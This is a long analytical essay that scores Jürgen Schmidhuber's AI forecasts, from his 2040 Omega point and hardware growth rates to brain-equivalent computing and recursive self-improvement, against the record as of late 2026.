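# Jürgen Schmidhuber's AI forecasts from the 1990s to the 2020s, and how they have turned out

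## Who Schmidhuber is and how his forecasts can be scored

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in January 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units) and on software that improves itself. Since 2003 he has predicted in print that a break in history he calls Omega will come around 2040, when the gaps between major events would shrink to zero. He has also predicted that machines will outperform people and that AI will spread into space, and he has argued against fearing AI doom, the outcome in which advanced AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. Some of his dates have passed, so readers can compare those forecasts with what happened.

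### The work behind the forecasts

Schmidhuber's early work was on self-improvement. His diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), starts from the claim that no small set of algorithms can capture the essence of learning. A learning system should therefore work not only on each problem but also on its strategies for solving it, on its strategies for improving those strategies, and so on. One scheme in the thesis used a hierarchy of pools of programs. Programs in a higher pool rewrote those in the pool below and were rewarded when the rewritten programs did better. Schmidhuber also built a small self-extending programming language and tried to get it to organise itself. It produced no concrete case of self-reference, which he attributed in the abstract to the machines of the day having far too little capacity. He offered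 the thesis as inspiration rather than as a practical guide.

Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, describes the thesis more grandly, as the first publication of concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself, including the process by which it improves. He adds that computing then cost about a hundred million times more than it does today. The two accounts are compatible, since an algorithm can be concrete and still achieve little on the hardware available, but someone who read only the later account would not guess how modest the earlier one was.

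In 1997, Schmidhuber and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network that can carry information across long sequences, where earlier networks lost the training signal from distant steps. LSTM made him known outside the research world. According to KAUST, the Saudi university where he now works, his lab's networks were on three billion devices by the mid-2010s, in products such as Android speech recognition and Google Translate. Schmidhuber also used LSTM in his forecasts, citing it in a 2006 paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, as evidence that software was keeping pace with hardware.

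The third piece of work is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) explains the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The designer supplies a starting program that already tackles the task somehow, and a utility function, the formal statement of what the machine is trying to maximise. The typical choice is all the reward it can still expect: u(t) = E( r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t) ). Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life and h is everything that has happened to it so far.
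2. The designer also writes axioms. They describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, whatever anyone knows about the environment, and the starting software itself, axioms included.
3. While the starting program works, a proof searcher runs beside it. It tries out programs that write candidate proofs, each about some candidate replacement for the machine's current code.
4. A checking routine looks for one particular theorem: that switching to this replacement now has higher utility than continuing to search for another.
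5. When the routine finds a valid proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

The claim of optimality rests on the fourth step. The theorem compares the switch with all further searching, including any better rewrite that the search might have found later. The machine therefore does not accept a small improvement when further searching would be better, as measured by its own axioms and utility function. It also leaves a helpful rewrite unused if the benefit does not follow from the axioms. Even a million successful trials of a shortcut would not be enough unless the axioms implied a higher expected reward from those trials. In 2006 Schmidhuber acknowledged that no practical implementation existed.

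### His posts, and what he stands to gain

Schmidhuber has been scientific director of IDSIA, an AI lab in Lugano, Switzerland, since March 1995. In 2003 he wrote that a coming upheaval in computing would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's. He was predicting the success of his own lab's research, so he had a stake in the forecast.

In 2014 he co-founded NNAISENSE, where he was president until 2017 and then chief scientist. KAUST says the company's aim is to build the first practical general-purpose AI, though Arab News' *Who's Who* describes a narrower business in industrial inspection, modelling and control. A founder raising money for general-purpose AI benefits if investors think it is near. By March 2026 Schmidhuber was writing on his blog that the company had become less focused on general AI and turned to asset management.

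The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) named him director of its AI Initiative in September 2021. He recruits faculty there and deals with public and private organisations in Saudi Arabia and abroad, so he has an interest in governments continuing to spend on AI.

His newest position is the most relevant to his forecasts. On 24 September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed him Chief Scientific Advisor, alongside his existing positions. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) says he will help guide its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which hopes to start a compounding cycle of discoveries that improve machine intelligence. The announcement also says the future lies in "Physical AI". That month Schmidhuber argued in a technical note that full self-improvement will need self-improving hardware as well as software. He has long held such views, so the appointment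 hardly explains them, but he now advises a company whose plans depend on those views being right.

Schmidhuber has also argued for years that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, fail to credit earlier researchers, including him. LeCun told The New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve for many, many things". Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had not given any examples. His supporters include David Ha of Sakana AI, who wrote the preface to Schmidhuber's long June 2026 essay about his group's work in Munich. The newsletter writer akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, quotes Ha's view that virtually every core building block of modern AI systems appeared within a few months of 1991. Ha's company hired Schmidhuber three months after the essay came out, so Ha is well informed but not impartial.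 akmaier accepts much of the case for Schmidhuber's priority, but adds that publishing an idea in 1991 is a different achievement from making it work at scale.

This matters to the forecasts because Schmidhuber's argument for Omega extrapolates from his list of history's great turning points. He included, with a question mark, the mathematical theory of universal AI, which Marcus Hutter had developed on a grant of Schmidhuber's. A critic who distrusts his account of the past will also distrust a forecast extrapolated from it. It is easier to settle whether an event happened by a given year, and doing so doesn't require deciding who invented what.

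### The 1990s: an aim without a date

Schmidhuber likes to sum up his career as an attempt to build a machine smarter than himself and then retire. USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a profile from about 2017 on the website of his university in Lugano, dates the aim to when he was about 15, which would be the late 1970s. VideoLectures' *Jurgen Schmidhuber* gives another version, in which he wants to build "an optimal scientist". On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he recalled forming the dream of self-improving AI as a teenager. These are all later recollections, and none gives a year by which the machine should exist.

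He published mostly technical work in the 1990s. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) presented a program that could change the probabilities of its own future instructions, including the instructions that make such changes. A fixed top-level routine undid any change that did not increase the rate of reward. In one test, the program had to write the correct number into each of 30 variables, without information about which of its 19 instructions mattered. It averaged about 1.4 correct variables a round without self-modification, including one that was correct from the start, and about 23.7 with self-modification after a million rounds, which took roughly half a day on a workstation. In a small maze, the average trip took 12,637 time steps without self-modification and eventually about 80 with it.

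These are toy problems, and Schmidhuber wrote that he had not designed them to impress. He came closest to a prediction when he described how the program broke its own records. It would stall for a long time and then break its record several times in quick succession, a pattern he compared to the history of science. He wrote that an observer could never rule out that a system that looked stuck was about to make a revolutionary discovery. He saw no significant theoretical limit to what such a system might learn, but this is a claim about what is possible in principle, and it has no date. His 1997 essay *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* is about whether the universe is computable.

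Schmidhuber's earliest known forecast that gives a date is from 2003, when he was 40. In the conclusion to *The New AI*, he listed four great moments in computing, noted that each had come about twice as fast as the one before, and extrapolated to a radical change by 2015 and an Omega point around 2040. German-language interviews from the 1990s may contain an earlier dated forecast.

### Rules for scoring

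Scoring one of Schmidhuber's forecasts requires a date, an event that an outsider could measure, and a source from the time he made it.

Schmidhuber's retelling of his 2003 forecast shows why the third is necessary. In 2003 he called it a "very naive and speculative guess" driven by wishful thinking, and wrote that "optimists should expect" the next radical change by 2015. In the introduction to the 2006 paper, he repeated the extrapolation without calling it a naive guess, and wrote "we" instead of "optimists". He added serious doubts at the end of that paper, but someone who read only the introduction would think the forecast was much firmer than it originally was. Forecasts are therefore scored on their original wording, including any hedges, and a forecast that survives only as a recollection counts from the day he recalled it.

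There are five possible verdicts, as of December 2026:

- Correct: the event happened by the date he gave.
- Partly correct: one part of the claim held and another failed, or the event came but clearly late.
- Wrong: the date passed without the event.
- Not yet due: the date is still ahead, however the evidence looks so far.
- Too vague to score: the claim has no date, or no event that two people with opposite sympathies could agree had occurred.

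*2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a paper for a 2006 AI summit, is a good place to try these out because Schmidhuber graded his own predictions in it. He looked 25 years ahead, to 2031. He called predictions "trivial" if they naively extrapolate current trends, and "nontrivial" if they anticipate revolutionary breakthroughs that most people will not believe in until they happen. His example of such a breakthrough was the World Wide Web, which hardly anyone foresaw in 1985. He said he would mostly keep to trivial predictions.

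In the plainest of these forecasts, Schmidhuber said that computers would keep getting about 1,000 times faster per decade, so by 2031 they would be at least a million times faster than in 2006. The forecast has a date, a measurable outcome and a source from its time, but it can't be scored until 2031. The million figure is cautious, because at 1,000 times per decade computers would be a million times faster by 2026 and about 30 million times faster by 2031. He also said that the supercomputers of 2031 would have 10,000 "brain powers", since those of 2006 had about one hundredth of a brain's raw computing power (operations per second, whatever the software can do). This is harder to score because it depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts, and he referred only to "frequent estimates".

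A second prediction, which he also called trivial, was that fairly general problem-solving programs would exceed most if not all humans "in many domains of commercial interest". It is not yet due either, and its wording can be interpreted in many ways. Scoring it fairly requires choosing the tasks, and the people to compare the programs with, before looking at the results. He called it trivial because he thought so many experts would agree with it, though he cited no survey of them. If he was right about that, the prediction could come true without being strong evidence of his foresight in particular.

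Nontrivial predictions would be better evidence, but when enough people make them, someone is always right. Schmidhuber himself wrote that after every stock market crash, one can find some "prophet in the desert" who saw it coming. A fair tally therefore has to include the misses.

The paper contains something close to a nontrivial prediction. Schmidhuber asked whether practical variants of the Gödel machine would start a runaway evolution of self-improving minds around 2031. He gave a date but only posed a question, so this is too vague to score. He was bolder about timing, suggesting that past scientific revolutions might follow a pattern that could show when the next one would come, though not what it would be.

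## The Omega point: why he expects a break in history around 2040

Schmidhuber has derived the year 2040 in two ways, from the history of computing and from the history of humanity. He calls the expected break Omega, a name he took from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who used it for the point when humanity reaches its next level. The more common name is the technological singularity, when technical change becomes too fast for people to follow. Schmidhuber prefers Omega, partly because it sounds like "Oh my God".

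### Four breakthroughs in computing

The older derivation uses the four great moments that Schmidhuber listed in 2003:

- 1623: Wilhelm Schickard builds the first mechanical calculator.
- 1834–40: Charles Babbage conceives the programmable computer.
- 1931–41: Kurt Gödel works out the limits of proof and computation, and Konrad Zuse builds the first working programmable computer.
- 1990: Tim Berners-Lee creates the World Wide Web.

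The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If each new gap is half the previous one, the next breakthroughs are due in 2015, about 2027, about 2034, and so on. The remaining gaps add up to 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years, so infinitely many breakthroughs would fit between 1990 and 2040.

When each gap between events is half the one before, all the future gaps add up to the last gap. Any such series therefore converges on the date of the last event plus the last gap, whatever the events were, so the forecast is only as reliable as the choice of events.

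Small changes to the list move the date. Counting the last gap from Gödel's 1931 paper gives 2049. Replacing the Web with the first commercial microprocessor (1971) and counting from 1936 puts Omega in 2006. Schmidhuber left out such hardware because he regarded the tubes, transistors and chips of those decades as predictable, incremental progress, a judgment that chip designers might well dispute.

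### Human history in lifetimes

In 2006 Schmidhuber extended the pattern to the whole history of modern humans. His unit was a lifetime of 80 years, an age many people have reached throughout recorded history. He placed the subjects of "the major chapters in history books" 2^k lifetimes before 2040, and allowed each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". The last column of the table shows which steps he kept in a 2012 talk.

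| k | Years before 2040 | Computed date | His events | Kept in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40,960 | c. 38,900 BC | Modern humans start colonising the world from Africa | Yes |
| 8 | 20,480 | c. 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow | No |
| 7 | 10,240 | c. 8200 BC | Farming, first permanent settlements | Yes |
| 6 | 5,120 | c. 3100 BC | Writing, Sumer and Egypt | No |
| 5 | 2,560 | c. 520 BC | Greek democracy and science, Old Testament, major Asian religions | Yes |
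| 4 | 1,280 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science | No |
| 3 | 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, sea exploration, guns, Renaissance, European printing, Reformation | Yes |
| 2 | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines | No |
| 1 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory | Yes |
| 0 | 80 | 1960 | Post-war society, peak of the population explosion, first spacecraft | No |
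| −1 | 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web, perhaps the theory of universal AI | Yes |
| −2 | 20 | 2020 | Still to come | No |
| −3 | 10 | 2030 | Still to come | Yes |

In this form, Schmidhuber assumed the 2040 date rather than deriving it, and counted backwards. The older events can't confirm the assumption, because they would fit almost any nearby date equally well. If Omega were in 2140, the bow would lie 20,580 years before it instead of 20,480, a change of half a percent. Only the events in the last few rows can distinguish 2040 from 2140, and those are the hardest to rank. Schmidhuber made the same point about AI in his other 2006 paper, where he said that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

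The error bars are also wider than they look. On the argument's logarithmic scale, bars of 10 percent either side cover about 29 percent of the timeline, so an event picked at random would have about a three in ten chance of landing inside one. Schmidhuber could also choose events from all of history, and he named several in most rows.

### Dividing by four, and starting at the Big Bang

In *When creative machines overtake man*, the transcript of a January 2012 TEDx talk in Lausanne, Schmidhuber (2012) divided the time left until Omega by four at each step instead of two. This drops every second event, including writing, which he had called the most important invention of recorded history. It also drops 2020, so the next event is due in 2030, ten years before Omega. He made the change before 2015 and 2020, so he wasn't hiding a failed prediction, but it removed the dates before 2030 at which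 the pattern could have failed. He also kept using the older scale in an update of the 2006 paper (Schmidhuber, 2012), which measures history as 2^9 lifetimes.

*Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a third version of the pattern, which he found in 2014. He starts with the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang and keeps dividing by four. The first steps give him the origin of life (3.5 billion years before Omega), mobile animal-like life (900 million), mammals (220 million), primates (55 million) and the first hominids (13 million). Then come stone tools (3.5 million), controlled fire (800,000) and anatomically modern humans (200,000). From there the series covers the same period as the 2012 talk, with different dates and often different events.

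| 2012 talk: years before Omega | Event | Big Bang version: years before Omega | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Humans leave Africa | 50,000 | Humans start colonising the world |
| 10,000 | Farming, first villages | 13,000 | Farming, first settlements |
| 2,500 | Major religions, ancient Greeks | 3,300 | Iron Age population explosion |
| 640 | Renaissance, printing press, exploration | 800 | Guns and rockets in China |
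| 160 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory | 200 | Industrial revolution, telephone, germ theory |
| 40 | Web, cheap computers, mobile phones | 50 | End of the Cold War, the Web, cheap computers |
| 10 | Still to come | 13 | Still to come |

Every interval has grown by nearly 30 percent, yet Schmidhuber again found a milestone for every step. The dates for farming and the spread from Africa moved with the scale. The Greeks and the printing press no longer appear, although in the talk he had said that the age of the Greeks and the great religions fell "precisely" on its mark. If the great events of history lay on one scale, a scale 30 percent longer should miss most of them. He found events to fit both, which suggests that history has enough candidates for many scales. He reported that he had also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions and that "only quarters seem to work",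 but he gave no count of hits and misses for any of them.

He has also changed the next date slightly. In 2022 he put it at "more or less the year 2030", although 13 years before 2040 is 2027. In a December 2025 revision, headed *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, he changed it to 2029. He also added a shorter version of the pattern that rests on three past events, each about a thousand times more recent than the one before: the Big Bang 13 billion years ago, the first hominids 13 million years ago and the start of civilisation 13,000 years ago. Next, he suggests, a revolutionary period lasting just 13 years may be about to begin.

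### The dates against the record

The oldest dates on the 2006 list are the least accurate. Modern humans had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, so they had left Africa before Schmidhuber's date of 41,000 years ago, and even before the 45,000 his error bar allows. His date better fits their arrival in Europe, and he did link it to Cro-Magnon man, the early modern population there. His date for the bow is further off. Small stone and bone points from Sibudu Cave in South Africa, which some archaeologists interpret as arrowheads, are more than 60,000 years old, about three times his figure.

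His date for farming fits the evidence better. People in the Near East were cultivating wild cereals by about 11,500 years ago, just outside his error limit of roughly 11,300, and had domesticated crops about a thousand years later. Between 2006 and 2022, however, he moved his date for farming by 27 percent and his date for the spread from Africa by 22 percent, both more than twice the error he had allowed. The new date for Africa is closer to the evidence, but the new date for farming is further from it.

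In recorded history, where the dates are firmer, the results are mixed. Writing fits, and so do the inventions around 1880. With a 10 percent error, the row for 1400 covers the years 1336 to 1464. That range includes Gutenberg's press and the Chinese fleets, but not the height of the Mongol Empire, Columbus's voyage or the Reformation. Schmidhuber used the Web in both derivations, but it has to be dated to 1990 for the computing series and to about 2000 for the lifetimes series. The 1990 date is 25 percent too far from Omega to fit the lifetimes series.

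### Did 2015 and 2020 bring anything large enough?

The computing series required a change on the scale of the Web in 2015. The best candidate is deep learning, which took over speech and image recognition in the years just before. But in 2003 Schmidhuber was confident that the 2015 upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and provably optimal search. In 2022 he wrote that such mathematically optimal AIs were still not feasible in practice, and that practical AI relied on "suboptimal" techniques such as neural networks. The 2015 forecast was therefore partly correct at best, since he was right only about the timing, and only if deep learning counts as the upheaval.

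The prediction for 2020 is too vague to score, because he never said what would happen apart from faster computers. Someone could propose the pandemic or large language models as the event. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly three years late, which is about 14 percent of the 20-year interval and might pass as "not much more than 10 percent". History books may eventually settle whether it ranks with writing or the steam engine, but no one can look that up now. In practice Schmidhuber decides how events rank, and his latest timeline goes straight from 1990 to 2029, skipping both 2020 and 2022.

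Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello raised this problem in a reply printed with Schmidhuber's 2012 update. They called his breakthroughs "tendentiously picked" to suit the kind of AI he pursues. They said the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium was, "without question", Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The critics were right that the choice of milestones was open to bias. Few people would choose Watson today, which illustrates how hard it is to rank recent events.

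### Schmidhuber's case against himself

Schmidhuber made the best objections himself, at the end of the 2006 paper. He wrote that he was born in 1963 and so should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. Because he very much wanted to witness Omega, he added, he might be finding patterns that suited his wishes and ignoring those that did not. His method leaves him a great deal of choice, which is a weakness when the forecaster has a motive to prefer one answer, although the motive doesn't make the forecast false.

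He then imagined a historian in 1525. European printing had begun around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had followed after another 24. The historian adds the last gap to the date of the last event and concludes that history will converge around 1540. This is the same calculation that gives 2040 from the Web, and the gaps halve just as neatly. The lifetimes list is not much stronger evidence for 2040, even though it has eleven events rather than three, because most of the eleven are too old to help date Omega.

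His third objection was about memory. If people and history books give equal space to longer periods the further back they go, such as one chapter for events one to two lifetimes ago, one for two to four, and one for four to eight, the periods will halve in length towards the present, whatever happened in them. Schmidhuber suggested that this might explain why people in every age have predicted that the end was near. He also pointed out that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*, had supported his forecast with lists from contemporary historians, who presumably share the bias.

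If the apparent acceleration comes from memory, history should seem to converge on whatever year the observer is living in, but if it is real, the point of convergence should stay fixed. In 2006, that year and Omega were 34 years apart, less than a tenth of the distance from Omega to any event before 1700. Only the last four filled rows of the table could distinguish the two explanations, and those are again the ones Schmidhuber chose with the least hindsight.

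The broad claim that human history has sped up over tens of thousands of years survives his own objections, but the specific date does not, because they explain how a sincere person could have arrived at 2040 even if no such date existed. He has at least not pushed Omega back, placing it around 2040 in both 2003 and 2025. In the Big Bang version, however, he reduced the objections to advice to take it all "with a grain of salt".

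### Other people's lists

Other forecasters have tried the same thing with other milestones. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed several attempts. The closest to Schmidhuber's is Gerald Hawkins's formula for the years of fundamental shifts in human thought:

M(n) = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

The sum in brackets approaches one third, so the dates converge on 2053. Hawkins also divides by four and ends close to Schmidhuber's date, but this is limited support because he fitted the formula to five data points, and it puts shifts at about 1543 and 1926, where none of Schmidhuber's scales has a step. Laurent Nottale and colleagues arrived at about 2080 using economic crises.

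Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected turning points from various sources and found that they best fitted an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows down. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the pace of change was doubling every decade. Twenty years later, Modis wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. He expects the next milestone around 2033, and it may be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. That is a few years after Schmidhuber's 2029, so a large advance in AI around 2030 would fit both theories. The theories differ on whether later milestones will come faster or slower.

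Modis's evidence has the same weakness as Schmidhuber's, because he too decides what counts as a milestone. His dates are generally averages of clusters of events, which gives him more room for choice. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis also argues that every natural process of exponential growth eventually turns out to be an S-curve. If so, acceleration must end, but that alone doesn't show whether it will end before 2040 or long after.

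### Has growth kept accelerating?

Population and economic output are better tests because nobody has to choose the milestones. Andrey Korotayev, who models long-run population growth, links population N to technology T:

N′ = a(bT − N)N and T′ = cNT

Better technology supports more people, and more people improve technology faster. The equations produce a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, much as Schmidhuber's series does. Real population followed such a curve for a long time, but Sandberg notes that it has not since 1970.

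The economy seems to have stopped accelerating at about the same time. According to Cold Takes' *most important century ebook*, growth has been "pretty steady" over the last few generations. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, dates today's rate of exponential growth to around 1950. Schmidhuber's lifetimes series has steps in 1960, 2000 and 2020, with each interval half as long as the one before, so it needs the fastest acceleration in history during decades when neither population growth nor economic growth sped up. He could reply that these figures miss what matters about an invention like the Web, but then his case would again depend on how he ranks events.

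The best outside support for some kind of break comes from the economist Robin Hanson. As Sandberg reports, Hanson found that world output over two million years fits three periods of steady growth, in which it doubled every 224,000 years (hunting), 909 years (farming) and 6.3 years (industry). Each new period began with a rapid jump. If the periods last for similar numbers of doublings, the next jump would come some time this century. That makes a break around 2040 possible, but Hanson's jumps interrupt steady growth and do not follow a series of ever closer milestones.

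The predicted date for Omega has not yet arrived. The spacing of past events gives no good reason to prefer 2040 to 2060 or 2100, so the date needs other evidence, above all about what computers can do. The next events are due in about 2027 in the computing series, 2029 in the latest Big Bang version, and 2030 in the series measured in lifetimes. Because these dates are so close together and there is no agreed ranking of events, almost any major advance in the next few years could be counted as a successful prediction.

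## Computing power and superhuman AI: what he predicted and what happened

Schmidhuber has predicted how fast hardware would improve, when it would match the human brain and when AI would outperform people. These predictions are a more direct test of his forecasting than lists of past breakthroughs.

### How fast hardware improved

In 2006 Schmidhuber expected computers to get about 1,000 times faster every decade, and he thought computing power per euro had recently been growing at that rate too. In his 2012 talk, he put the growth in computing power at 100 to 1,000 times per decade per Swiss franc, and 100 times per dollar. By 2017 he had settled on ten times per dollar every five years, or 100 times per decade. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he wrote that this slower trend had held since Konrad Zuse's computer of 1941.

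Over the 20 years from 2006 to 2026, growth of 1,000 times per decade would give a total increase of 1,000,000 times, while growth of ten times every five years would give 10,000 times, a hundred times less.

Supercomputers have roughly followed the lower rate. The TOP500 list ranks them twice a year by their speed on a standard test. TOP500's *June 2006* (2006) lists IBM's BlueGene/L first, with 280.6 teraflops (trillion calculations per second). China's LineShine led in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 million teraflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine is about 7,800 times faster than BlueGene/L was, which works out to just under 90 times per decade.

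Cost has improved more slowly than speed. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the number of calculations per second a dollar buys doubles every 2.95 years for the best graphics chips of their day and every 2.07 years for those typically used in machine learning. Those rates amount to increases of about 10 times and 28 times over a decade. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a faster rate for recent AI chips, 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, but even that would yield an increase of only about 54 times in a decade. Schmidhuber's 2017 rate was therefore somewhat too high for cost, and his 2006 rate was far too high for both cost and speed.

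These comparisons depend on the precision of the arithmetic. TOP500 (2026) ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit (double-precision) arithmetic. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds, but according to its notes, AI training usually runs at lower precision, which is faster. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about a quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second, so about 280,000 H100s would nominally be a million times faster than BlueGene/L. The world has the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in 翁's Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026).

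Schmidhuber did not say which measure he meant when he forecast a million-fold speed-up for 2031, and whether it is within reach depends on the measure. By the TOP500 measure, it requires a machine 128 times faster than LineShine within five years, but the past rate of improvement would produce one about nine times faster. By the 16-bit measure, a large enough AI cluster could meet the forecast today.

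He also underestimated how much companies would spend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computing used to train leading language models at five times a year, which would be nearly ten million times in a decade. Chips have improved much more slowly than that, but companies have bought many more of them and run them for longer.

### When computers matched the brain

Schmidhuber predicted in one of his 2006 papers that some computers would match brains in raw computing power by 2015, and in the other that many would have substantially more by around 2020. Checking either forecast requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, and his own estimates have varied enormously.

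In 2006 Schmidhuber estimated that the supercomputers of the day had about 1 percent of a brain's computing power. If he meant machines like BlueGene/L, this implies that a brain does about 28 petaflops, or 28,000 trillion calculations per second. In 2011 he put the figure at "a few trillion instructions per second", roughly ten thousand times less. In 2017 he wrote that ten billion brains together probably could not exceed 10^30 meaningful operations per second, which allows each brain up to 10^20. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 calculations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

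| Estimate for one brain (operations per second) | Some computers match it by 2015 | Many have substantially more by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A few trillion (Schmidhuber, 2011) | Correct | Correct |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | Correct | Correct |
| 2.8 × 10^16 (implied by Schmidhuber, 2006) | Correct, barely | Depends on precision |
| 10^20 (Schmidhuber's upper limit, 2017) | Wrong | Wrong |

The fairest way to judge the forecasts is by the standard he used when he made them. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 33.9 petaflops, just above the 28 required, and the second-fastest fell well short. The first forecast is therefore correct, though he predicted "some computers" and only one qualified. By late 2020 only eight machines on the TOP500 list exceeded 28 petaflops, too few to count as "many". Even on the more recent list in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*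 (Balci, 2026), a machine with twice that speed ranked 36th. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, about 90 of the AI chips that Nvidia released in 2020 could together reach 28 petaflops, and many organisations had that many, so the second forecast is partly correct.

Schmidhuber also predicted in 2006 that individual machines would approach the power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. Going from 1 percent of one brain to ten billion brains requires a 10^12-fold increase. At 1,000 times per decade, that would take 40 years, until 2046, so the forecast was slightly optimistic even on his own numbers. At the rate TOP500 leaders have improved, it would take until the late 2060s. In 2017 he expected affordable networks the size of a human cortex in about 25 years, and cheap computers as powerful as all human brains a few decades later. This forecast suggests a much slower timetable,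 though it doesn't strictly replace the earlier one because it was about cheap computers.

### General problem-solvers and human-level AI

Schmidhuber expected programs to outdo most humans in many commercial fields by 2031. He said explicitly that they did not have to be universal, so weaknesses in other fields do not count against his forecast.

AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some very difficult intellectual work. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a basic logic problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such proofs have little direct commercial value, but programming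 has a great deal, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The same general models also translate, summarise documents and answer technical questions better than most people can.

The forecast came true about five years early if "most humans" means people in general, which is the more natural reading of his words but also the easier standard to meet. If the phrase means most professionals in each field, the forecast is not yet due.

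His forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said he had "no doubt" that AI comparable to human intelligence would arrive within the next few decades, with superhuman AI very soon afterwards, though he added that no one could say exactly when. A few decades have not yet passed, and he named no test for deciding when AI has reached human level.

In his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber predicted that an AI would first learn, through its own curiosity and planning, to be as smart as a small animal. Human-level AI might then follow soon after monkey-level AI. AI has not developed in that order. Language models learned to write essays and prove theorems without first learning to find their way around the world like an animal. AI can therefore be far above human level in mathematics and below it in physical tasks, which makes it difficult to say when "human-level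 AI" arrives, let alone how soon superhuman AI follows.

### Self-improvement in hours or days

Schmidhuber made his boldest claim about speed in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview published on the forum LessWrong in 2011. The interviewer asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. He answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work, such as the Gödel machine, seemed "almost there".

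The best evidence so far shows a much slower acceleration. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

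AI now helps improve AI, as Schmidhuber expected. But doubling the pace of research still leaves months between generations of models, and people still run the companies that build them. The 2011 forecast is not yet due. He gave only a probability, without a number, so it will be hard to call the forecast wrong even if no such jump occurs.

His 2006 question about runaway Gödel machines remains too vague to score. AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, which removes one obstacle to building such a machine. But the machine would also need axioms that described the real world well enough to prove that a change to its own code would be useful. AI companies instead test changes to their models and keep the ones that work.

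In his September 2026 note, Schmidhuber said that self-improving software was already practical. His view that full self-improvement also needs self-improving hardware is in tension with his 2011 answer, because software can rewrite itself in seconds but new chips need factories, materials and time. The two claims don't contradict each other, since a sudden jump in software could still come first, but together they suggest that the whole process would take far longer than days. The hardware claim has no date and is too vague to score.

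### Did progress come the way he expected?

Schmidhuber was right that much more computing power would bring large advances in AI. In 2006 he wrote that many difficult tasks would become easy "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms". About a decade later, in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that simply scaling up existing methods would produce many superhuman results. He was also right that the future of AI lay in processing sequences, since language models work on sequences of text.

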